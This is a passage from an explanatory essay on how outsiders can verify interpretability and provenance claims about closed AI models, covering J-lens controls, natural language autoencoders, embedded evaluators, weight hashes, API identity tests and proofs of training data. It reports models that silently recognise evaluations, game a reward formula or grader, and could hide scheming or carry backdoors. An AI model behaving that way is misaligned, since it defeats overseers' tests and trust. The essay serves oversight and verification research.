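The compute required is a more practical problem. Twenty random copies are enough for significance at the 5% level, since 1/21 is just under 0.05. Running them takes little compute for a probe on a small model, but one lens for Inkling took about 300 chip-hours, so twenty would take about 6,000. Some controls need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimum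 requirements, partly because a study that passes a long checklist can seem more rigorous than it is.

The sensible response to these objections is to choose controls that fit the claim. An auditor who only wants to know whether an activation contains information about spiders needs just the mismatched-prompt control, because it doesn't matter whether that information came from the embedding of "webs". A claim that the model computed "spider" as a step towards "eight" also requires the randomised-layer control and an intervention that would fail if the model had reached "eight" without that step.

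## Outside verification of claims about closed models

Outsiders can run all of these controls on GPT-2 or Qwen but none of them on Claude, because each control requires the model's activations, and only Anthropic can compute Claude's.

Testing an open model does not show whether a result reported for a closed model is correct. If someone at Anthropic had miscounted, and swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in 40% of trials instead of the reported 70%, Wang and Reid would still have measured 52% on Qwen.

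### What the invited commentaries examined

Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the J-lens paper. The contributors to the collection by Dehaene and colleagues examined different things:

| Commentators | Question | Evidence they used |
|---|---|---|
| Dehaene and Naccache | Does the J-space resemble the workspace in their theory of the brain? | The paper's data, and new tests that Anthropic ran on Claude at their suggestion |
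| Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious | Do the results show a workspace, and what would follow for consciousness and moral status? | The paper's data |
| Nanda | Is the science right, and is the lens useful? | The paper's data, and new experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B |

Dehaene and Naccache influenced the evidence about Claude the most. For instance, they suspected that the paper's estimate of about 25 concepts in the J-space was too high, because several words might describe one object or scene. Further analysis found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

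They also proposed a test in which people must avoid an obvious response. In Anthropic's version, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was then told to name either the implied concept or something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's lens vector in layers 9 to 13 hardly affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made Claude fail to avoid it about five times as often. In layers 18 to 22, the same ablation made the word less likely under both instructions.

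This result deserves more weight than one from a test Anthropic devised itself, because the idea came from outside and the experiment could have failed. But Anthropic ran the experiment and chose the prompts and layers. The commentary also gives no result for another proposed test, of whether a system can follow the pattern of a whole sequence as well as its local regularities.

In the Eleos commentary, Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence that Claude has some representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single stream with shared mechanisms. The J-lens selects directions by how strongly they affect the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects elsewhere in the model even if they have nothing else in common. Only someone who can intervene on Claude could test this, by comparing them with other directions that affect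 the output equally strongly.

Another of their objections would be much easier to resolve. The paper reports that certain attention heads copy J-space vectors better than other vectors on average. Suppose a head scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on four J-space vectors and 0.3 on each of four other vectors. The J-space average is higher, at 0.5, although the head copies only two of the four J-space vectors well. Anthropic could resolve this objection by publishing a table of the individual scores, without giving anyone access to the model.

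Nanda checked the reported data for simpler explanations. In Claude's mental arithmetic, for example, the intermediate results appear at successive layers in the right order. Nanda was reassured that the same bands of layers appear when using directions that Anthropic computed without the J-lens, by averaging differences between activations. This rules out many faults in the lens, but not a mistake in how Anthropic recorded the activations, which would affect both methods.

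Signed commentaries have an advantage over the usual anonymous peer review, because readers can see which objections the reviewers still had at the end. But like ordinary peer reviewers, none of the commentators reports running an experiment on Claude's activations.

### Natural language autoencoders and Claude Opus 4.6

Outsiders are in a similar position with the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in sentences instead of single words. To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation. The second reads only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving ĥ. Training rewards close reconstructions, which the researchers measure by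 the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation can allow a good reconstruction even if some of its sentences are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Anyone can catch that kind of error by reading the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

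Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The paper's main findings on that model differ a lot in how much outsiders can check:

| Finding | Anthropic's supporting evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions answered some English prompts in Russian because they took the user for a Russian speaker | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | Nothing, since the early versions and the data are private |
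| When a rigged tool returned 492, the model reported 491, which it had already worked out | A separate method for tracing which features affected the answer | At most the behaviour, and Anthropic withheld the system prompt |
| Asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one because a formula in its instructions rewarded even numbers | Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" made odd answers more common | The behaviour, which did not appear to replicate on the public API |
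| The model recognised some tests without saying so | The measured rate moved as predicted when researchers changed the prompts or steered the model | Nothing about the rate in Claude |

The third case shows how hard it is to check even behaviour from outside. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves report the failure on the API and attribute it to sampling settings. They add that small changes in the prompt or in numerical rounding can also change the answers. Their explanation is reasonable, but an outsider who kept getting unexpected results could not tell whether these factors were the cause or the API was serving a slightly different model.

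The fourth matters most for safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary from Anthropic, reports that explanations indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations from claude.ai.

The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if a grader marked any of them as aware. If the grader marks each explanation independently with probability q, the share of transcripts counted is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. With q = 0.006, that share is 26%, so the headline figure could come from the grader marking only about one explanation in 170.

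Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. That is good agreement, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 0.6%. The low rate on real conversations shows that the grader does not make mistakes that often on everything, but it might on benchmark problems, where awareness is harder to judge. For example, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though recognising a format is not quite the same as believing that one is being tested. The measure can also underestimate awareness, as it did on Anthropic's blackmail test, where it found less than the model openly expressed.

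An outsider could check much of this without access to Claude's weights by regrading the stored explanations. Using another company's model as the grader would help, since Anthropic's own models did much of the original assessment. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether explanations were factually accurate, and Opus 4.6 graded a separate auditing experiment.

Anthropic instead released training code and trained NLAs for several open models. With these, anyone can measure how often an NLA produces false statements about Gemma, or whether it reports test awareness less often when prompts are more realistic. But the open-model NLAs were also trained on a different mix of data from Claude's. Activations from chats made up half of the mix in the reinforcement learning stage for the open models, and a far smaller share for Claude. If someone found many more false statements on Gemma than on Claude, either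 the model or the training mix could be the cause.

### The access that each kind of claim requires

"Access to the model" can mean anything from an API key to a desk in the developer's office. How much a verifier needs depends on the claim. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a model's features on a six-level scale. A probe supports only a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention. Adding claims about behaviour, methods and training gives the following:

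| Claim | Example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves in a certain way | It gives an even number when asked for an odd one | The exact version, the full prompt and the sampling settings |
| An activation contains some information | "Spider" is readable in the middle layers | Raw activations, or a server that applies the outsider's own lens |
| The model uses that information | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 to 6 | The right to run interventions, including controls that the developer did not plan |
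| The effect has a certain size | The swap works in 70% of trials | The right to choose new prompts, and a list of every prompt the developer tried |
| The developer built the tool as described | The lens averages over a thousand sequences | The fitting logs, code and corpus, or permission to refit the lens |
| Something in training caused the behaviour | Untranslated answers led to replies in Russian | The training data, and preferably earlier versions of the model |

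For the replies in Russian (last row), a verifier would learn more from reading the faulty training examples than from reading activations. To show that those examples caused the problem, someone would have to retrain the model without them.

Letting an outside verifier choose the prompts probably adds the most value for the least risk. The verifier could write fifty questions, state the expected answer for each swap, and give the developer only a hash of the file. The developer would then freeze its code and settings before seeing the questions. Neither side could adjust its part after seeing the results.

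Every row also requires proof that the model on the server is the one in the paper. Developers could provide most of this proof by publishing a hash of the weights with each paper, which would reveal nothing useful about the weights. A verifier on site could later hash the files, check that the result matches the published hash, and load them. The verifier should also rerun some logged prompts and compare the probabilities with those in the log, in case the researchers measured a different version from the one they hashed.

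### Running experiments without holding the weights

Researchers can already experiment on a model's internals without having a copy of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models on its own computers. A user writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. NDIF runs it on the shared model and returns only the values the user asked to save.

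NDIF exists mainly because few academics can afford the hardware for the largest models. The models it hosts have public weights, but a developer could offer outsiders the same kind of service for a closed model.

The main danger is that someone could reconstruct parts of the model. Suppose a component multiplies its input by the secret matrix [[2, 1], [0, 3]]. Setting the input to (1, 0) gives the first column, (2, 0), and setting it to (0, 1) gives the second, (1, 3), so two interventions reveal the whole matrix. Real layers are much larger and contain nonlinear steps, so reconstructing them would take far more work, but a developer still has good reason to refuse unlimited interventions that return raw activations.

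For many claims, the verifier does not need the raw activations. A test of the spider swap needs only the model's answer, so the server could return one word per question. But the verifier then could not check whether the server performed the swap correctly.

Control requests can partly make up for this. A second swap at the same layer undoes the first, so the activation should return to its original value and the model should answer 8 again. If it answers 6 or produces nonsense, the implementation is faulty. This check would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest developer could fake the answers.

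### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, the leading developers have moved towards a different solution, letting outsiders work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that it can show the evidence to evaluators, who should have no equity in the company.

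春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six METR team members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). How well this arrangement can verify a claim about a model's internals depends heavily on what is redacted. If METR confirmed a result but had to leave out the prompts, the layers and the success rate, readers would have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That would be an improvement, but nobody else could build on the result. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

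OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research, and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. For claims about a model's internals, the choice of assessor may matter as much as the level of access. An expert on risk reports might not think to use the randomised-layer control even with full access, and an interpretability expert could not use it without being able to run interventions.

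Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators access during development. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before that. Apollo is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, the NLA findings support the argument. Only early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, so an evaluator with only the final model could not have investigated that behavior.

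These arrangements are too new to have produced much. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's view as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Reviewing a company's argument in this way is useful, but it is different from repeating its activation measurements. Apollo also worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test how well OpenAI's training methods reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. No outside body seems to have published a repeat of a developer's measurement of a closed model's activations in 2025 or 2026, though evaluators may have done so privately.

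### Proposals for certifying claims

A verifier with access to a closed model still has to decide what to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. This is better than a general inspection because the developer has to commit to claims that could turn out to be wrong.

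Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that "subversive reasoning would be detected". The fourth claim depends most on interpretability, since a model might reason without writing its reasoning down.

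To test that last claim, evaluators could plant a hidden motive in a model and see whether the developer's methods find it. Anthropic ran a similar test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs, compared with under 3% without them. Even the higher rate is far too low to support a claim that subversive reasoning would be detected, although identifying a motive is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and the test covered only one model.

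Lan and colleagues propose a system for interpretability research as a whole. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform at any time, and experts would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines for professional auditors. They compare this with medicine, where the GRADE framework rates how certain the evidence is. The platform would also track what each claim depends on. The 26% figure, for instance, depends on the NLA, the choice of 50 tokens and the grader. If someone found a fault in the grader, everyone could see which other results needed rechecking.

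This would make it easier to find known problems, most of which are now scattered across blog posts and chat servers. But for closed models, a public platform could assess only the reasoning and the published data. Someone with access to the model would still have to check the measurements. Lan and colleagues also say that nobody should rely on the system until people have tested and refined it in practice, so certificates for interpretability findings are probably some way off.

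### Whether wider access is worth the risk

There are serious arguments against wider access. Every additional person or server with access to the weights gives thieves another way to steal them, and the developer cannot recall stolen weights. Training data may contain private information and trade secrets. Outside evaluators also take up staff time that the developer might otherwise spend fixing the problems the evaluators are looking for.

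The computing required is a weaker objection, at least for the J-lens. Nanda reports that fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour for four prompts on eight H200 chips, or two chip-hours per prompt. Ten prompts were enough for good results on Claude, so a verifier could fit a new lens to a model of similar size in about 20 chip-hours.

NLAs take much more compute to train. Even for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, or 576 chip-hours. A verifier would probably have to use the developer's finished NLA, and any faults in it would affect the verifier's results too.

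One argument for giving outsiders access to closed models is that developers now base decisions that affect everyone on evidence from inside those models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, the model could have been safe or could have recognised the tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Anthropic's researchers helped the audit before release by steering the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, which they could not have done with access only to its answers.

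Measurements that only the developer can make are likely to become more important to the public if it can no longer learn much from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety, partly because relying on what models write down has become less safe. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

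The risks of access differ too much between claims for one rule to suit them all. Developers could publish individual scores, full prompt lists and hashes of weights for every paper at almost no risk. Most intervention tests could run on a restricted server. Developers could reserve the riskiest forms of access, such as raw activations and training data, for on-site evaluators checking the few claims on which a decision to release a model depends. For a claim like the one about Sonnet 4.5, the evaluators should choose their own test scenarios, run the steering themselves, and repeat it with random directions of the same size.

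## What model weights do not show about their origin

If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, outsiders could repeat the spider swap and run every control on the model itself. They still could not tell from the weights what text Anthropic had trained it on, in what order, or when training ended. Researchers who work on open models are already in this position. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls published weights "only a shallow snapshot of the model's training process".

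### Four questions about provenance

People who ask where a model comes from may want to know any of four things, and the weights help answer some of these much more than others.

| Question | What the weights can show | What else one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the bytes that the authors used? | Yes or no, given something to compare them with | A hash from the authors |
| Is this the model behind the reported results, or behind a public service? | Whether it gives similar scores or similar text | A dated hash and logs of the original runs, or access to the service |
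| What data and procedure produced it? | Some of the text that it has memorised | The data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) |
| Who made it, and when? | Almost nothing | A signature and a timestamp |

A model's hash and benchmark scores can match a company's even when the name on the upload is false. If someone steals the company's model and uploads it under their own name, the file is the same, so both checks still pass. Descriptive files that come with the weights, such as a model card, don't show who made the model either, because anyone can edit them.

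### Why one set of weights fits many histories

The general argument that weights do not settle their own history runs as follows:

1. The weights are the end state of training. Each step overwrites the previous values, and the file contains neither the training text nor the earlier values.
2. More than one history can lead to the same end state, or to one so similar that no practical test could tell them apart.
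3. A hash depends only on the end state, so histories that lead to the same weights also lead to the same hash.
4. So neither the weights nor their hash can show which of these histories took place. A claim about the history needs other evidence.

Different training histories can produce identical weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts y as wx, and starts at w = 0. Training reduces the error ½(wx − y)², so with a learning rate of 0.5, one step adds 0.5 × x × (y − wx) to w. One step on the example x = 1, y = 2 gives w = 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. One step on x = 2, y = 1 gives w = 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the two models have identical files even though they learned from different data.

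Training on different data would not produce the same billions of weights by accident. Even two runs on the same data usually end with slightly different weights, because of small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer who wants to lie can simply claim that training started from the final weights. More subtly, an attacker can design training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each update pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

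The premise therefore holds for histories that somebody could report, even if they are very unlikely to have happened. This is enough for the argument, because a person who downloads a model has only the developer's report to go on. A possible remedy is to set strict rules about which histories count as valid, so that far fewer would fit any given set of weights.

### Traces of the training data

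Weights do carry some traces of their past. If a model can reproduce a long, unusual passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation by subtracting the model's loss on the passage from its average loss on text it was not trained on. (The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct next token.) If the loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 0.5 on the passage, memorisation is 2.5, which means that the model gives each token of the passage, on average, about e^2.5 ≈ 12 times the probability expected from its loss on unseen text.

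Weights can rule out some training histories. If a model recites chapters of a novel, a developer's claim that the model never saw it is hard to believe. But the model could have learned the text from the book, from quotations on websites, or from the output of another model that had memorised it. Failure to recite a passage is much weaker evidence of what a model saw, because memorisation can fade. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, it peaked just after the model had trained on a text and then declined.

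The investigator also has to know what to look for, which can be difficult even when all the data is public. Willison asked Olmo 3, whose training data is public, about himself and got the false answer that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OlmoTrace searches the training data for phrases that match an answer, but none of the documents it highlighted were related to him.

Someone can also plant a trace. A little fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) is enough to make a model recite a text or call itself by another model's name. An investigator who finds such a trace in the final weights can't tell whether it came from the main training run or from later fine-tuning.

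### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the secret key with the file's hash, and anyone can use the public key to check the result. An attacker who replaces both a file and its published hash still can't produce a valid signature for the new file without the secret key.

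A valid signature does not show that the signer trained the model, since people can sign files they copied from someone else. Developers can also sign statements, for example that they used only licensed text. Signing makes it harder for them to deny later that they made the statement, but it does not make the statement more likely to be true. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes what developers usually wrote in model cards about their training data as "general and unverifiable claims", and a signature would not have made those claims easier to verify.

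A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. To get one, the developer either sends the file's hash to an independent service, which adds the date and signs both, or publishes the hash in a public log that nobody can edit without being noticed. A developer could still timestamp ten different models and later reveal only the one that suits them, so a good timestamp also covers a statement of what the file is, such as "the model behind the scores we announced today".

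A commit date is weaker evidence because it comes from the committer's own computer. Dates matter even for small claims. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports no known earlier J-lens for Olmo 3, whereas *olmo-3-7b-jlens* lists one by Neuronpedia for the same base model. The matrices could not show which lens came first.

### Reflection 70B

A September 2024 release shows how much confusion a missing timestamp can cause. On 5 September, Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as "the world's top open-source model". The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested Reflection and found it did worse than the Llama model it was supposedly based on. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and mixed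 up weights from several models, and that the version on his company's own servers was better.

Shumer then gave a few people access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got impressive scores from it, though still below the announced ones. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024), Artificial Analysis added that it could not "independently verify exactly what we were testing". Shumer's company uploaded new weights, which did significantly worse than the private API. Meanwhile, users found evidence that the Reflection API was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

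Nearly a month after Reflection 70B launched, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem along with the weights, data, training scripts and evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) says that Chaudhary had found a bug in the evaluation code that inflated some of the original scores. The score on the maths benchmark MATH fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two other scores rose slightly. Chaudhary could reproduce some of the suspicious answers but denied that the API had ever used Claude.

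A Reddit user replied that a month was long enough to fine-tune a new model that sometimes called itself Claude, which would make the API's earlier behaviour look innocent. There is no proof that anyone did this, but the released files cannot rule it out. If Shumer had timestamped a hash of the weights on 5 September, anyone could have checked whether the later file matched, but not which model was answering on the private API.

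### Which model is an API serving?

If a model's weights are public, outsiders can test whether a service is running them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, run the published weights on their own computers, send the same prompts to the API, and compare the two sets of answers. If both come from the same model, an API answer should resemble a local answer as much as two local answers resemble each other. The researchers measure resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers match, and calculate

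distance = (average match among local answers) + (average match among API answers) − 2 × (average match between local and API answers)

Suppose each answer is a single word. The local model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two local answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a local answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the API also answered "yes" 80% of the time, the distance would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0. Real samples seldom give exactly zero because they vary randomly, so the researchers repeat the calculation many times with both sets of answers from the local model. They flag the API only if its distance is larger than almost all of the distances from these repeats.

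With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of Llama models offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose models all passed. The researchers disclose this, and they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

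A flag does not show that a company swapped the model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers also varied less than they should have, which different sampling settings could explain. The host's software can also affect results. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes surprisingly different benchmark scores for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at different hosts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, traced one flag to a missing space at the start of every answer, which shifted all the characters by one position. When they restored the space, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service in 21% of trials instead of 100%.

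Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one API answer per prompt. They generate 100 answers locally, score all 101 by how unlikely their words are under the local model, and record where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes it hard for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and send those questions to the real model. But the test is poor at detecting mild compression. It flagged 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

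Honest providers also change the temperature (how random the answers are), penalise repetition or add their own instructions, and a dishonest one might replace only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these cases. Honest changes tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, whereas a substitute model produces a few very surprising ones. So they first choose the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then count the answers that are still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected. They set the limit for this count by running the claimed model themselves with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

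When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. The researchers also adapted the two earlier tests to allow for the same legitimate configurations, but on short answers neither ever detected the main substitutes at this rate.

But even *API-TAIL* rarely detected when the older Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B. When the older model ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even if it supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for research, because a careless author might confuse two neighbouring versions of the same model.

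Passing a test of a model's identity is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5, and warns that passing does not certify a service because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The altered Qwen model that wrote "BLUE LANTERN" after a particular tag would pass any such test whose prompts did not contain the tag.

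Outsiders cannot run a closed model locally, so they can only compare one service with another, or with itself at an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to do this by requesting a single token many times and comparing the probabilities the API returns. Auditors can do better if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of the overall mix of answers from checks that use the provider's random seed. With the seed, an auditor can work out which token the model should have chosen at almost every step.

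### Proof of training data

None of these tests reveals which data a developer used. For that, Choi and colleagues propose a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The verifier gets to see the data, the code and the weights, and must keep them secret. Repeating the entire training run would be the simplest check, but it would cost as much as the original, so the verifier relies on samples. The scheme works as follows:

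1. Before training, the developer hashes every document in the dataset, then hashes the list of hashes together with a random number. The result is a seed.
2. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document would change both completely.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
4. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and confirms that the starting weights follow from it and that the last checkpoint is the released model.
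5. For each segment, the verifier takes about 1% of the documents and measures how well the model had memorised them before and after. Memorisation should jump for documents from that segment.
6. The verifier looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, or in which the loss on unseen text changed abruptly.
7. The verifier retrains the suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and checks that the results are close to the recorded checkpoints.

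The seed prevents the forgeries described earlier. A developer can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because changing any example also changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer also can't start from a model secretly trained on other data, a trick that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns about.

Choi and colleagues argue that, for most large networks, it is hopeless for a developer to try random seeds until an honest training run on false data happens to end at the right weights. Rearranging the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's output. Ten units already allow 3,628,800 arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument is informal and has exceptions, such as simple linear models, which end near the same weights from any start.

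The memorisation measurements also limit how much data the developer could have skipped. Suppose the change in memorisation falls below some level for 10% of unseen documents but for only 2% of the documents in a segment. Skipped documents should behave like unseen ones, so if the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of its documents would fall below that level. Therefore κ can be at most 2/10, or 20%. With samples of 1%, these tests add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, not counting any retraining.

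Choi and colleagues tested the scheme on a GPT-2 model with 18 segments. It detected a fake history made by joining two separate runs, because after the join the model no longer showed memorization of the earlier segments. It also detected invented checkpoints halfway between two real ones.

A developer can still cheat, most easily by adding a little undeclared data. The memorisation tests can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. A large addition shows up as unusual movement in the weights, but a modest one is detectable only if the verifier happens to retrain the segment that contains it. If the verifier retrains 2 of 18 segments at random and the developer cheated in one, the chance of catching it is 11%. If the developer cheated in nine, it is 76%. The developer could therefore add a few copyrighted books, or a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when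 given a secret phrase. The developer could also edit the final weights slightly, or secretly lower the learning rate to disguise a larger addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call their scheme an opening proposal.

The scheme also doesn't show who wrote the documents. If another company's model had generated the entire dataset, every test would still pass. Nor does the scheme apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers, because nobody can hash those answers in advance. Reinforcement learning is now important in training models to reason, so the proof would cover only part of such a model's training.

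Some developers publish enough for outsiders to do part of this checking. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models with many intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. This let Choi and colleagues run their memorisation tests on Pythia, and they found the expected jumps, which were clearer in the larger models.

### Which stage of training produced a feature

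Interpretability researchers often want to say that training caused something inside a model, for example that reinforcement learning taught it to recognise tests. Readouts and interventions on the finished model can't show when or why a representation arose. To show that it arose during a particular training stage, researchers need checkpoints from before and after that stage. To establish why, they should also repeat the stage from the earlier checkpoint without the suspected cause.

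Some events in training are hard to detect from a model's final weights. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, to track how many directions the models' activations fill. They found that this number changed in three phases, not all in the same direction, starting with a rapid collapse. Someone with only the final weights could not have discovered this sequence.

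The J-lenses for Olmo 3 show both how useful checkpoints are and how much work remains. *Olmo 3* (Ai2, 2025) presents the release as a "model flow", which includes the stages of training as well as the finished models. The lenses use 24 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter base model, spanning pretraining on general text, a second stage called midtraining, and a third that extends the length of text the model can handle.

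The files for the 24 checkpoints hold results for only 32 fixed random directions at layer 20, whereas a full lens matrix for one layer has 4,096 rows. For each direction v, the author computed Jᵀv, which shows which changes at layer 20 would push the final vector towards v. Comparing these results between two checkpoints gives an estimate of how much the whole matrix has changed. Full matrices are available only for the finished model, at 16 layers.

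After the author subtracted the part of each vector that passes through the layers unchanged, the lens became steadily more similar to the finished model's lens as training went on. Lenses from two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, after training had converged, had a similarity of 0.9735. Lenses from two samples of prompts at a single checkpoint had a similarity of only 0.987, so much of the small difference between the two checkpoints may be noise. The author advises against interpreting smaller changes.

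This is good evidence that training, and not just the model's architecture, produced layer 20's average effect on the output. It does not show when any particular concept became readable, because the random directions do not correspond to words. To find out when "spider" became readable, someone would have to fit full lenses before and after midtraining and repeat both the readout and the swap on prompts that the model answers correctly at both points. If "spider" became readable only after midtraining, midtraining would be the likely cause. Because a new stage can change the data and the learning rate together, someone would have to rerun it with the old data and the new learning rate to tell which mattered. The checkpoints stop before the model learns to act as an assistant. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* is meant to fill that gap, but it contains no lenses yet.

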